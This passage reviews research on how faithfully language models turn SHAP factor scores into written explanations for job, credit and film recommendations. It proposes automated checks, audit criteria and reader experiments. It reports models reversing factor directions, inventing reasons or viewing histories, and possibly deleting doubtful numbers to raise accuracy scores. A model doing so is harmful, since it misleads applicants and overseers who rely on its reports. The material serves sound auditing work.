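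Trying to improve the style can make the order worse. In the same paper, language models revised the 100 texts over two rounds, with one agent pointing out disagreements with the SHAP table. In some trials, a second agent also suggested ways to make the text flow.

| Reviser | Correct positions before | After, without style advice | After, with style advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.5% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
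| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 89.7% | 97.5% | 74.8% |

The style agent's suggestions were often good writing advice. For example, it might recommend grouping similar factors, which reads better but breaks an order based on importance. It sometimes proposed reversing a factor's direction so that the text agreed with common sense. A builder who wants smoother texts should allow changes only to the wording and keep the order and directions fixed.

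### Better instructions and stronger models

Much of the worst evidence comes from small models, and careful instructions and stronger models both reduce the errors. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues compared a short prompt with a longer one that contained the same data but told the model to make each factor's rank and direction clear. Four models gave the right direction for 76.8% to 92.4% of factors with the short prompt and 95.8% to 98.8% with the longer one.

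People also make mistakes at this task. Members of the research team wrote 60 explanations under the same long instructions and got about 97% of the directions right, roughly the same as the language models. Some of their errors were ambiguous sentences rather than reversals. An organisation that replaces hand-written explanations with texts from a good model may therefore lose little accuracy on ordinary cases. But it would produce many more texts, and a model's errors are more likely than those of several writers to repeat across similar people.

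In Van den Bulck and colleagues' study, the two most expensive models were the most faithful, and neither showed a significant difference between social groups in how accurately it reported the scores. claude-sonnet-4-6 cost 20 times as much as gpt-4o-mini per input token. Some organisations may also prefer a small model because they can run it on their own computers and keep applicants' data private. They would get less accurate explanations, at least with the small models tested in the study.

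The reply is therefore largely right about direction. However, on the three German values that sound bad but aren't, the two best models were correct only 80% to 94% of the time. Their remaining errors are more likely where the record is surprising. An applicant is least able to notice an error there, because the false reason is the one she would have expected.

Texts written by stronger models also still differed in what they covered. When the prompt stated the applicants' race and gender, claude-sonnet-4-6 noted in some law school rejections that neither had played a part in the decision. It did so for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white and changed nothing else, their rate fell to 10%.

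The note was true, but it used up part of the text's 250-word limit. Texts with the note mentioned 10.7% of the factors outside the top three, while texts without it mentioned 23.6%. Non-white applicants therefore learned less about their own applications when the model was given their race (14.7% of those factors) than when it wasn't (28.0%).

This pattern accounts for most of claude-sonnet-4-6's 17 significant differences in coverage, which are half of the 34 found across all five models. The count overstates the number of separate problems because a single note that mentions both race and gender can appear under three measures. Leaving race and gender out of the prompt removed most of the notes. Neither of the two best models then showed a significant difference between groups, although samples of 100 people could miss small differences.

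gpt-4.1 showed a subtler difference in tone. It wrote less positively to boys than to girls about their predicted failure, and relabelling girls as boys lowered the tone of their texts to match. No comparison with the factor scores would detect this, because the tone can change while every reported factor stays correct.

None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models will probably reverse the direction of fewer factors, judging by the link between price and accuracy in the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues. But high average accuracy on ordinary records would not show that the problem is solved, since the 2024 models already achieved that. Van den Bulck and colleagues recommend testing on factors with a surprising direction and on refusals that none of the leading factors support. A builder can find both kinds in past records before choosing a model.

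## Checking each explanation before it is shown

A better model makes fewer errors, but its average accuracy doesn't help the applicant who receives one of its wrong texts. A site can stop many of these texts by comparing each one with its record before anyone reads it:

1. Extract the claims. A language model, the *extractor*, turns each claim in the text into a row with a factor, a direction, a rank, a value and a record identifier. It leaves a field empty if the text doesn't supply it.
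2. Compare the rows with the record. Ordinary software does this by fixed rules.
3. Send errors back. The writing model receives each error with the correct entry and gets at most two more attempts.
4. Fall back to a template if the last attempt also fails.
5. Log the result. The site stores the final text, the extracted rows, the failed checks and the versions of both models under the recommendation identifier.

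The extractor needs a list of factor names but shouldn't receive the scores, because it might then report the record's contents instead of what the text claims. Van den Bulck and colleagues withheld the scores from their extractor. They also chose an extractor from a company whose models had written none of the texts, since language models tend to favour text from their own family. The writing model can return the record identifiers in a separate field beside each sentence, so they don't have to appear in the text.

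### Three minimum rules

Pratama and Tseng propose three rules for every text:

- *Membership*: the text names only factors that the writing model received.
- *Direction*: the direction of each named factor matches its sign in the record.
- *Coverage*: the text names the factor with the largest contribution.

The explanation from their credit system failed all three checks. They point out that the checks need no model calls or human review. That is true of the comparison, but something must first find the claims in the free text, and that step can go wrong.

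Suppose the writing model produces this invented text about job A:

> We recommend this job mainly because you have all five required skills, including Python, in which you are certified. Your steady career growth also helps, although the job's senior level counts against you.

| Factor | Extracted from the text | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Skill match | Raises the score; rank 1; 5 of 5 skills; Python from CERT-31 | Raises the score (+0.035); rank 2; 4 of 5 skills; Python from CV-207 |
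| Career growth | Raises the score; rank 2 | No such factor |
| Experience | Lowers the score; rank 3; senior job (JOB-A) | Raises the score (+0.025); rank 3; mid-level candidate, senior job (CV-207, JOB-A) |
| Location | Not mentioned | Raises the score (+0.09); rank 1; same city (FORM-207, JOB-A) |

Career growth breaks the membership rule, the claim about experience breaks the direction rule, and the missing location breaks the coverage rule.

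Pratama and Tseng call these conditions necessary but not sufficient. A partly corrected version of the text shows why:

> We recommend this job mainly because you have all five required skills, including certified Python. Its location and your experience level also help.

This version passes all three rules but still gives skills as the main reason, credits the candidate with a fifth skill that the software didn't find, and presents a skill from her CV as certified. The software needs rules for the other fields too. The order of the factors should match the size of their contributions, with an exception for near ties. Numbers should match after rounding. An identifier should lead to an entry that supports that particular fact with the kind of evidence the wording implies. CERT-31 fails this test because it is a certificate in SQL.

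The extractor that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used had only two options for direction, +1 and −1, so it would have to misreport a correct sentence such as "The salary made no difference to this job's score". A builder should add "no effect" for factors that contributed nothing and "not given as a reason" for facts that the text mentions only as information.

Some claims can't be checked against the record, such as a reason why a short journey to work makes someone a better match. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect unreasonable claims of this kind by measuring *perplexity*, which is how unexpected a sentence is to a language model. When they rewrote 47 assumptions to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for all but five. But when they reversed the SHAP tables, so that the writing models had to defend absurd claims, average perplexity fell for two of the four models. The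 researchers suspect the models found plausible wording for the absurd claims. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) reports similarly uninformative results and drops the measure. It is safer to forbid uncheckable reasons in the prompt and reject any that the extractor still finds.

### Rank, sign and value accuracy

The rules decide whether one text can go out. To compare models or prompts, a builder also needs scores over many texts. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2024) proposed three for explanations written from SHAP values:

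- *Rank accuracy* is the share of factors in the right position.
- *Sign accuracy* is the share of factors with the right direction.
- *Value accuracy* is the share of stated values that are right.

All three use the same formula:

accuracy = correct entries / entries that the text states

In the first text about job A, skill match has the right direction but the wrong position, and experience has the right position but the wrong direction. The only number, five skills out of five, is wrong. Rank accuracy and sign accuracy are therefore each 50%, and value accuracy is 0%. The formula ignores factors that aren't in the data, so the invented career growth factor doesn't lower the scores. Leaving out location doesn't lower sign accuracy either. A builder who reports these scores still needs the membership and coverage rules.

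An omission can also distort rank accuracy. Suppose the factor scores rank location first, skills second and experience third. A text that omits location and names skills and then experience scores 0%, because it places both factors one rank too high, even though their relative order is right.

Results also depend on how the formula treats values that the text doesn't state. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues leave them out, while He and Martens count them as correct. Suppose a text names four factors, states values for two of them and gets one wrong. Counting the unstated values as correct gives a value accuracy of (1 + 2) / 4, or 75%. Leaving them out gives 1 / 2, or 50%.

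Counting omitted values as correct rewards vagueness. A text that states only one of the four values and gets it wrong would score 75%, compared with 0% if omitted values were excluded. Excluding them doesn't solve the problem completely, because a model can still raise its score by deleting a doubtful number. A report should therefore also give the number of values stated. In He and Martens' experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, value accuracy rose from 99.0% to 99.8%, and some of that rise could have come from replacing a wrong number with a word like "many".

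### Sending errors back

He and Martens' revision trials show how well models correct explanations when they learn what is wrong. The 100 texts came from five data sets on students, football, credit, diabetes and strokes, and five language models revised them in each of five designs. This table shows how many texts the system judged unfaithful when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the work:

| Feedback to the writing model | At the start | After one revision | After two revisions |
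|---|---|---|---|
| The factor and the type of error | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Instructions for fixing each error, summarised by a language model | 30 | 13 | 9 |
| The same instructions, written by fixed rules | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| Summarised instructions plus advice on flow | 30 | 20 | 28 |
| Rule-based instructions plus advice on flow | 30 | 22 | 25 |

In the simplest design, two revisions removed 90% of the detected faulty texts. Adding an agent that improves flow undid much of the benefit. With rule-based instructions and advice on flow, rank accuracy ended lower than it began on four of the five data sets.

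The simplest feedback worked best for Claude partly because detailed instructions can be wrong. In the case of the text that introduced its least important factor with "most critically", the instructions were to move sentences that were already in the right place and change nothing else, so the model left the text as it was. With vaguer feedback, Claude could find the right answer in its original prompt and choose how to fix the problem.

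Weaker feedback didn't suit every model. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp left 14 texts unfaithful in the simplest design, ten of them because the feedback was unclear. When it received instructions, it left only five unfaithful. A sensible default is to give the model the error and the correct entry, without telling it how to reword the sentence. Software can fill in both from the record.

When He and Martens allowed nine revisions, four of the five models improved little after about the second. At the end, the system still judged 27 texts unfaithful across the five models. He and Martens attributed 23 of these to the extractor, which had misread texts that were arguably correct and so needed no further revision.

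Many of the misreadings concerned rank. One text said that one factor had "slightly" improved a football team's chances and called the next a "minor" boost, and the extractor ranked them wrongly. In another version, Claude avoided the problem by calling them the second and third most important factors. The prompt can ask for such wording, although it makes the text a little stiffer. Naming fewer factors also helps. GPT-5's rank accuracy after two revisions was 96.8% with four factors and 82.9% with eight.

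He and Martens also replaced the single extractor with five models that voted on each field. Voting improved the results for four of the five models in most designs. With Claude in the simplest design, only one text still failed. Voting made DeepSeek's results worse because DeepSeek was the best extractor and the others could outvote it. Of 18 texts that the vote misread, DeepSeek had read 13 correctly. A builder should therefore test extractors individually before combining them.

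The experiment's main weakness is that the same check guided the revisions and measured their success. If the extractor overlooked an error, the writing model received no feedback on it, and the final count didn't include it. He and Martens inspected the texts that failed, but not the ones that passed. The fall from 30 to 3 therefore reflects only detected errors. To find out how many errors remained, people or a separate extractor would have to read a random sample of the texts that passed.

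Each retry also gives a faulty text another chance to pass the check. Suppose the check misses 10% of faulty texts and the writing model produces three faulty versions in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. This is another reason to stop after two revisions and use the template.

### Errors in the check

A check can release a faulty text or hold back a good one. Most extraction errors hold back good texts, because a misread value is unlikely to match the record by chance. Direction is an exception because it usually has only two options. If the text reverses a factor's direction and the extractor misreads that direction, the two errors cancel and the text passes.

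Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' extractor flagged all 60 texts that a model had written from shuffled SHAP values, and wrongly flagged only one of 53 good texts written by people. These results are encouraging, but shuffling usually creates several errors in a text, and the extractor only has to find one of them to flag the text. The test therefore shows little about how well the extractor catches a single mistake.

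In Van den Bulck and colleagues' study, people compared 100 extractions with the texts and found 94 fully correct. Of the other six, three had a wrong value, one had a wrong direction, one listed the wrong leading factors, and one missed a stated probability. With a sample of 100, the true share of correct extractions could be from about 87% to 97%. The researchers saw no pattern by social group, but six errors are too few to reveal one.

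Another approach is to have a language model judge the whole text. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues, 2026) calls this model the verifier. The verifier compares the text with the attributions, looks for omissions and unsupported claims, and accepts or rejects the text. It can catch problems that fixed rules don't cover, such as an invented reason why a factor matters.

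The best verifier, Qwen3 30B, correctly judged 95.21% of the explanations by the best writing model. Accepting every explanation would have scored 77.8%, because 731 of the 940 were good. The published accuracy and F1 score (another summary of correct and incorrect verdicts) together imply that the verifier accepted about 27 of the 209 faulty explanations (13%) and rejected about 18 good ones. Qwen3 30B was also the worst of the three models at writing explanations, so a model's performance at one task is a poor guide to its performance at the other.

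A model that gives a single verdict can also miss details. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) found that a model judging a whole set of extracted data missed mistakes in some fields that it caught when it had to score every field. Goh and Mueller recommend a scoring method that combines both kinds of judgement, which their company, Cleanlab, developed. A site could use such scores to find doubtful extractions and send them to a person.

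An invented example shows how both kinds of error affect what readers receive. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are faulty, and the check catches 90% of the faulty texts but wrongly flags 6% of the good ones.

| | Released | Held back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good texts | 846 | 54 | 900 |
| Faulty texts | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 856 | 144 | 1,000 |

The share of faulty texts that reach readers falls from 10% to 1.2%. More than a third of the texts held back are good, which matters little if the site replaces them with an accurate template but more if a person has to review each one. The proportion of false alarms also rises as the writing model improves. With only 20 faulty texts, the same check would hold back about 77 texts, 59 of them good. Reviewers who mostly see false alarms may stop looking carefully.

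The pass rate also differs from the share of good texts. The check passes 85.6% of the texts, although 90% are good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction:

share of good texts = (pass rate + *c* − 1) / (*c* + *g* − 1)

*c* is the share of faulty texts the check catches, and *g* is the share of good texts it passes. In the example, (0.856 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.94 − 1) gives 0.90, the true share of good texts. A builder can estimate *c* and *g* from a sample that people have labelled. The correction estimates the overall share of good texts, but it can't identify which texts are faulty.

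It also needs a reasonably good check, because the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. If *c* and *g* are both 0.60, the denominator is 0.20, so an error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes an error of five points in the result.

### Acceptance criteria

A reviewer needs pass marks that the builder sets before seeing the results. arc42, which publishes templates for documenting software, gives example pass marks for an AI lending system. In this example, every factor in an explanation must rest on data recorded at the time of the decision. Auditors examine at least 500 decisions each month, and at least 98% of the explanations must be understandable and fully supported. No explanation may contain an unsupported critical reason for a refusal.

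If a factor has no recorded source, arc42 requires the lender to send the application to a person instead of deciding it automatically. Pratama and Tseng recommend using a template when a text fails the check. Both are right because a template can replace a text that misreports a sound record, but if the record lacks evidence for a factor, a template would repeat the unsupported claim.

A sample of 500 explanations is enough to detect large problems but not small ones. With a pass mark of 98%, a system that gets 97% of its explanations right would still pass about one month in nine, while one that gets 96% right would pass about one month in a hundred. If none of the 500 explanations has a critical error, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 60 people in every 10,000.

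An overall pass mark can also hide a problem that affects one group. Suppose one group makes up 90% of applicants and 1% of its explanations are wrong, while 10% are wrong for everyone else. The overall error rate is 1.9%, so the system would probably pass. Such gaps can arise when surprising factors are more common in one group, as in the Saudi employee data. A random sample of 500 would include only about 50 people from the smaller group, and finding no errors among them is compatible with a true error rate as high as almost 6%. Finding no errors among 300 people would lower that limit to 1%.

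Van den Bulck and colleagues recommend generating the texts for such an audit in three versions: with group membership in the prompt, without it, and with it swapped. Comparing the versions can show whether a difference comes from the group label or from the rest of the person's data. The reviewer should also compare how often each group receives the template, because a check that flags one group's texts more often would give that group stiffer explanations.

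The site has to repeat the tests when it changes the writing model, the extractor, the prompt or the model that produces the scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing a check's measured error rates for another writing model assumes that the check behaves the same way on both. A new model may make fewer errors but express them in ways that are harder for the extractor to detect.

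A builder can test the check by planting errors in texts that people have confirmed are correct. Mermigkis and colleagues used six kinds of error: moving the top factor, moving a minor factor, reversing a direction, omitting a factor, adding an invented claim and cutting the text short. Planting one error at a time shows which kinds the check misses, which the test with shuffled tables could not show.

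These criteria combine arc42's monthly audit with suggested values for the rest:

| What to test | How | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Every text | Apply the rules for membership, direction, coverage, rank, values and identifiers | No failures after two revisions; otherwise use the template |
| Every record | Look for a source for each factor | No missing sources; otherwise send the case to a person |
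| Released texts | Each month, people compare at least 500 random texts with their records | At least 98% correct; no invented or reversed main reason |
| Each large group | People compare at least 300 released texts with their records | The same marks as for all released texts |
| The check | Plant each kind of error in 100 good texts, one error per text | At least 95 caught of each kind |
| Any new model, prompt or extractor | Repeat all these tests before release, including records with surprising directions | The same marks as before |

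## Testing what readers understand

A text can pass every check against the record and still mislead readers. Someone who reads that location raised a job's score more than any other factor might conclude that the site never recommends jobs in other cities. Builders can detect such misunderstandings only by testing the text on readers, and the results depend heavily on what the test measures.

### Four outcomes

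Studies of explanations often merge four outcomes: liking the explanation, understanding it, predicting what the system would do in a changed case, and knowing when to reject its advice. For job A, a researcher could measure them like this:

| Outcome | Task for the reader | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Rate "I am satisfied with this explanation" from 1 to 5 | Average rating |
| Understanding | Say which factor raised job A's score most | Share of answers that match the record |
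| Prediction | Say which job would rank first if job A's location were as bad as job B's | Share of answers that match the system's output |
| Rejection | Decide whether to follow each of several recommendations, some of them bad | Share of good ones followed and share of bad ones rejected |

The right answers to the middle two are location and job B.

Many questionnaires ask people to rate whether an explanation helps them understand a recommendation, but a reader who has misunderstood the explanation can still say that it helps.

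A test needs to measure both how often readers reject bad recommendations and how often they reject good ones. If 80 of 100 recommendations are good, someone who accepts all of them decides correctly 80 times without being able to tell good from bad.

### Explanations built from model signals

In *Interpretable Recommendations and User-Centric Explanations*, Leng, Liu and Ruiz describe a randomised experiment on their restaurant recommender, whose explanations draw on the signals the model used for its prediction. The 1,363 participants answered on behalf of their closest friend, which the researchers hoped would make them less concerned about how their answers looked. A short questionnaire about the friend's tastes determined which of six restaurants would be recommended. Participants then read about two restaurants that the friend had supposedly rated 4 out of 5, and saw the recommendation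 with one of four explanations or no explanation.

The online appendix to *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded LLM Explanations with Multigraph Attention* gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale. This table leaves out a fourth explanation, based on the tastes of the friend's own friends:

| Statement | No explanation | "Similar to two restaurants you like" | Text from SHAP values | Text from model signals |
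|---|---|---|---|---|
| The restaurant matched the friend's interests | 4.77 | 5.47 | 4.83 | 5.82 |
| The friend would try other recommendations | 4.31 | 5.02 | 4.81 | 5.24 |
| The explanation increases confidence in the system | – | 4.73 | 4.73 | 5.35 |
| The explanation shows what the recommendation is based on | – | 4.89 | 5.64 | 5.83 |

The text from model signals scored clearly higher than the SHAP text on the first three statements, but not on the fourth (p = 0.097). Even these ratings show why the outcomes need separate measures. People thought the SHAP text was much better than the "similar restaurants" text at showing why the restaurant was recommended, but when they read the SHAP text, they thought the restaurant matched the friend's interests less well.

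The wording probably explains part of the result. In the example printed in full in the appendix, participants first read that the friend's two favourites offer chicken wings, bike parking and a casual atmosphere, and suit both lunch and dinner. The text from model signals repeats all of these points. The SHAP text mentions the casual atmosphere, but also free Wi-Fi, options for children and a lively bar, none of which appeared in the introduction. A text that repeats the introduction will seem to match the friend's interests regardless of how the recommender works. The text from model signals also ends with a line urging the reader to try the restaurant, which the SHAP text lacks.

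Interest in further recommendations seems to have depended more on trust than on understanding. People who read the SHAP text rated the friend's interest 0.435 points lower than those who read the text from model signals. Adjusting for how well people thought the text showed its basis reduced the gap only to 0.340, but adjusting for trust reduced it to 0.077. Leng and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory. They also interpret their results as perceived usefulness and intentions, which is right, because none of the statements had a correct answer and nobody had to reject a bad recommendation.

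### A familiar reason can seem clearer than the real one

Manderlier and colleagues tested text explanations for their film recommender, which predicts ratings from a mixture of user types. They randomly assigned participants to four groups, and 326 people at their university completed the study, each judging three recommended films. One group saw no explanation. The other three each saw text that a language model wrote based on the user types, on films the participant had already rated highly, or on both.

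Readers of the texts about familiar films agreed more strongly than readers of the texts based on user types that they understood why the system had recommended the film (p = 0.037) and broadly how the system worked (p = 0.044). But the recommender doesn't directly use the familiar films when it predicts a rating, so the less faithful texts gave readers a stronger feeling of understanding.

The evidence for this is modest. All the statistically significant differences between groups were small or negligible, and the p-values would be too low if the tests treated each person's three answers as independent. The comparison also put the faithful texts at an unnecessary disadvantage. The prompt barred the language model from mentioning the weights of the user types, and the model wrote sentences such as one recommending *Forrest Gump* for its "epic and emotional story". Several participants complained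 that texts like this could apply to any film or any user. The model had the true factors, but participants never saw them. Texts saying that viewers with similar tastes rated the film highly would have made the test fairer.

The explanations did not change how much people liked the recommended films, since their ratings were similar in all four groups. Readers were slightly less satisfied with texts that combined both sources of information than with texts that used only one, and some couldn't follow the links between films.

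Vyas and colleagues ran a much smaller pilot of JobMatchAI with 15 active job seekers and five employed professionals. Participants uploaded a résumé, searched for jobs, read the explanations and adjusted the weights. They rated the explanations' helpfulness 4.17 out of 5, but their willingness to use the system for a real job search only 3.58. The pilot had no comparison group, so a simple template might have scored just as well. It also included no recruiters.

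The number of ratings is also unclear. Twenty whole-number ratings can't average 4.17, because their average has to be a multiple of 0.05. All seven averages from the pilot are possible with 12 ratings, so some participants may not have answered. Regardless of the number, the rating doesn't measure whether readers noticed what was missing. In the audit, about three in ten of JobMatchAI's texts omitted the most important factor.

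### Longer texts get higher ratings

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that ratings are a poor measure of faithfulness. Its film recommender follows paths through a network of viewers, films and features. It might recommend *Dark Water* because the viewer watched *Interstellar* and both are dramas. A language model wrote 18 kinds of explanation from prompts with different information, and 14 language models rated them all.

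The researchers then tested five kinds of text, with 20 texts of each kind, on 216 people. Each person saw only one kind and rated eight texts from 1 to 5 on each of six statements.

| What the writing model received besides the film's title | Average rating by people | Average rating by language models |
|---|---|---|
| The recommender's path | 3.12 | 2.61 |
| The viewer's history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
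| The viewer's history; told that the reader is a layperson | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| The viewer's history; told that the reader is a layperson and the goal is transparency | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| No path or history; told that the reader is a layperson and the goal is transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |

People gave the highest ratings to texts written by a model that had been given neither the system's reason for choosing the film nor the viewer's viewing history. The model made up a history or a fondness for some genre instead. Both people and language models gave the lowest ratings to the texts that contained the recommender's actual path.

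The path texts may have been rated low because they were short, not because people dislike true reasons. They were by far the shortest, averaging about 28 words, while the longest of the 18 kinds averaged about 150. Across the 100 texts in the user study, the correlation between word count and rating was 0.458 for people and 0.506 for language models. The path texts made up a fifth of those 100, so the study can't separate a preference for longer texts from a preference for texts without the path. A better comparison would give one writing model the path, withhold it from another and keep both to the same length. Whatever the cause, a builder who chose among these five kinds by rating would have discarded the only one based on the recommender's reasons.

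Participants were also judging recommendations for somebody else, so they couldn't use their own memory to spot an invented history. Wardatzky and colleagues accept that people might spot such errors more easily in explanations addressed to them. That would help readers catch false statements about themselves, but not about the recommender.

People gave the highest average rating of the six statements, 3.78, to the one saying that the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations. Yet the model that wrote the explanations had received no information about the recommender for 80 of the 100 texts. People's confidence that they could spot wrong recommendations therefore depended little on whether the text could help them do so.

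Individual readers disagreed widely. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.04 to 0.11 across the five kinds of text. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

Language models cost little to use as judges, and large ones can help predict which drafts people will like. But the model closest to the human ratings, Grok 4.1 Fast, had a rank correlation of only 0.409 with them. Even a judge that copied human ratings perfectly would reproduce people's preference for the texts with invented reasons. Wardatzky and colleagues recommend a separate audit of the facts.

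### A clinical explanation without clinicians

*NEURON* reports a score of 0.807 out of 1 for written explanations on "human-aligned" criteria, compared with 0.558 for raw SHAP output. The system predicts whether patients in intensive care with acute heart failure will die in hospital. A language model, gpt-oss:20b, gave these scores, and a different language model wrote the explanations. No clinicians or other people rated them, but the researchers plan a study with clinicians next.

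Each overall score is the average of four ratings:

| Criterion | SHAP values as text | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

Almost none of the written version's advantage comes from faithfulness. It comes from the other three criteria, which cover how sensible and useful the explanation seems. The writer of that version also received the patient's clinical notes, a set of medical thresholds and information from a medical terminology, while the SHAP text contained only SHAP values. The better scores could be due to this additional information as much as to the better prose.

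The researchers generated each explanation 30 times from the same patient data, so the averages show how much the texts and scores vary for that patient, but not how well the system would explain other cases.

The written explanations covered 94.2% of the attribution, excluding features with very small SHAP values and abstract numerical inputs that have no readable name. A feature counted as covered if the text mentioned it, but only 71.8% of the required items had the right name, value and direction together. Some of the mismatches may not be writing errors, because the test compared each text with newly sampled SHAP values instead of the ones the writer had received.

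### Explanations can change choices

Ratings also can't show whether an explanation leads someone to a worse decision. Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023) measured decisions directly in *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*. They asked 129 people which of about 400 films they had seen and liked, and used the answers to predict how much each person would like the others. Each person then made 12 choices, each from a set of three unseen films. In each set, the researchers expected them to like one film most and another least.

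In the neutral version, the explanation for each film gave two good points and two bad ones from real reviews. In the biased version, one randomly chosen film had three or four good points and few or no bad ones, or the reverse. Nothing in the explanations was invented, but the balance significantly affected which film people chose. An explanation that leaves out a job's main drawback could influence an applicant in the same way, even if every sentence agrees with the record.

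Balog and colleagues also found that the bias had a stronger effect when people saw the points as a list marked with thumbs up or down than when they read the same points as prose. The list made the balance easier to see, which helps readers if the balance is right but harms them otherwise. A structured format therefore doesn't necessarily make readers more careful.

### Can readers catch a wrong text if they also see the scores?

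None of these experiments directly tested whether seeing the scores helps readers find an error planted in the text.

Showing factor scores alongside the text should help readers catch some errors. If the text makes the plausible but false claim that job A's senior level counted against it, a reader who also sees a contribution of +0.025 for experience can find the error.

But she has to look at the number, know what the plus sign means and believe it over the sentence. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other healthcare professionals strongly supported SHAP charts, and most found them intuitive after a short explanation, although one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value is. Another approved of a chart because it matched what they would have guessed, which is a poor way to catch an error that also matches expectations. The record can even reinforce the mistake,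 since a hurried reader could take its raw value for experience, "mid-level; job is senior", as confirmation that experience lowered the score.

Both layers together will probably help an auditor, who has a reason to compare them, more than a job seeker who is skimming a list. A fairly simple experiment could test this:

1. Write correct texts for 16 job-matching records and have people confirm that each one agrees with its record.
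2. Make a second version of each text that reverses the direction of one factor and changes nothing else. In half of these, the false direction should be the one most people would expect.
3. Randomly assign job seekers to see the text alone, the scores alone or both. Everyone who sees a text gets eight correct and eight faulty ones, with no warning about errors.
4. After each case, ask everyone the same question about the factor in question, such as "Did experience raise or lower this job's score?"
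5. At the end, tell the two groups who saw texts that some contained errors, show them a few new cases and ask them to mark any sentence they think is wrong.

The question in step 4 makes the three groups comparable. People who see only the scores have no text to check, but their answers show how well readers understand the record on its own. The question comes before any mention of errors because people who know they are looking for mistakes will find more than ordinary users would.

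As an invented example, suppose that when the text is faulty, 15% of readers answer correctly with the text alone, 85% with the scores alone and 60% with both. Adding the scores would correct many readers, but the faulty text would still mislead a quarter of all readers, who would have answered correctly from the scores alone. The site should then show the scores first or shorten the text. If readers did equally well with the scores alone and with both, adding the text to the scores would do no measurable harm.

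For step 5, the researcher has to report false alarms as well as detected errors. A group that marks 70% of faulty sentences can tell them from correct ones if it marks only 10% of the correct ones, but it is guessing if it marks 70% of those too. The researcher also has to count results for correct sentences about surprising factors separately, because readers may judge by familiarity, rejecting these sentences and accepting false ones that sound familiar.

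The sample has to be larger than in JobMatchAI's pilot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share of readers who catch an error, the researcher would need about 165 people per group if each person judged one faulty text. Having each person judge eight faulty texts reduces that number, but the analysis must account for the tendency of one person's answers to resemble each other.

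Asking readers to rate their satisfaction after each text would also test the usual questionnaire. If they liked the faulty texts as much as the correct ones, a site could not rely on ratings to find reversed directions.

A further version could plant errors in the record instead. Each participant would receive a CV that lists R and a record that marks R as "not found", then decide whether to accept the resulting match score. The text "We found 4 of 5 skills that it requires" would be faithful to that record but wouldn't name the missing skill. A reader who saw the skills list could compare it with the CV and find the mistake.
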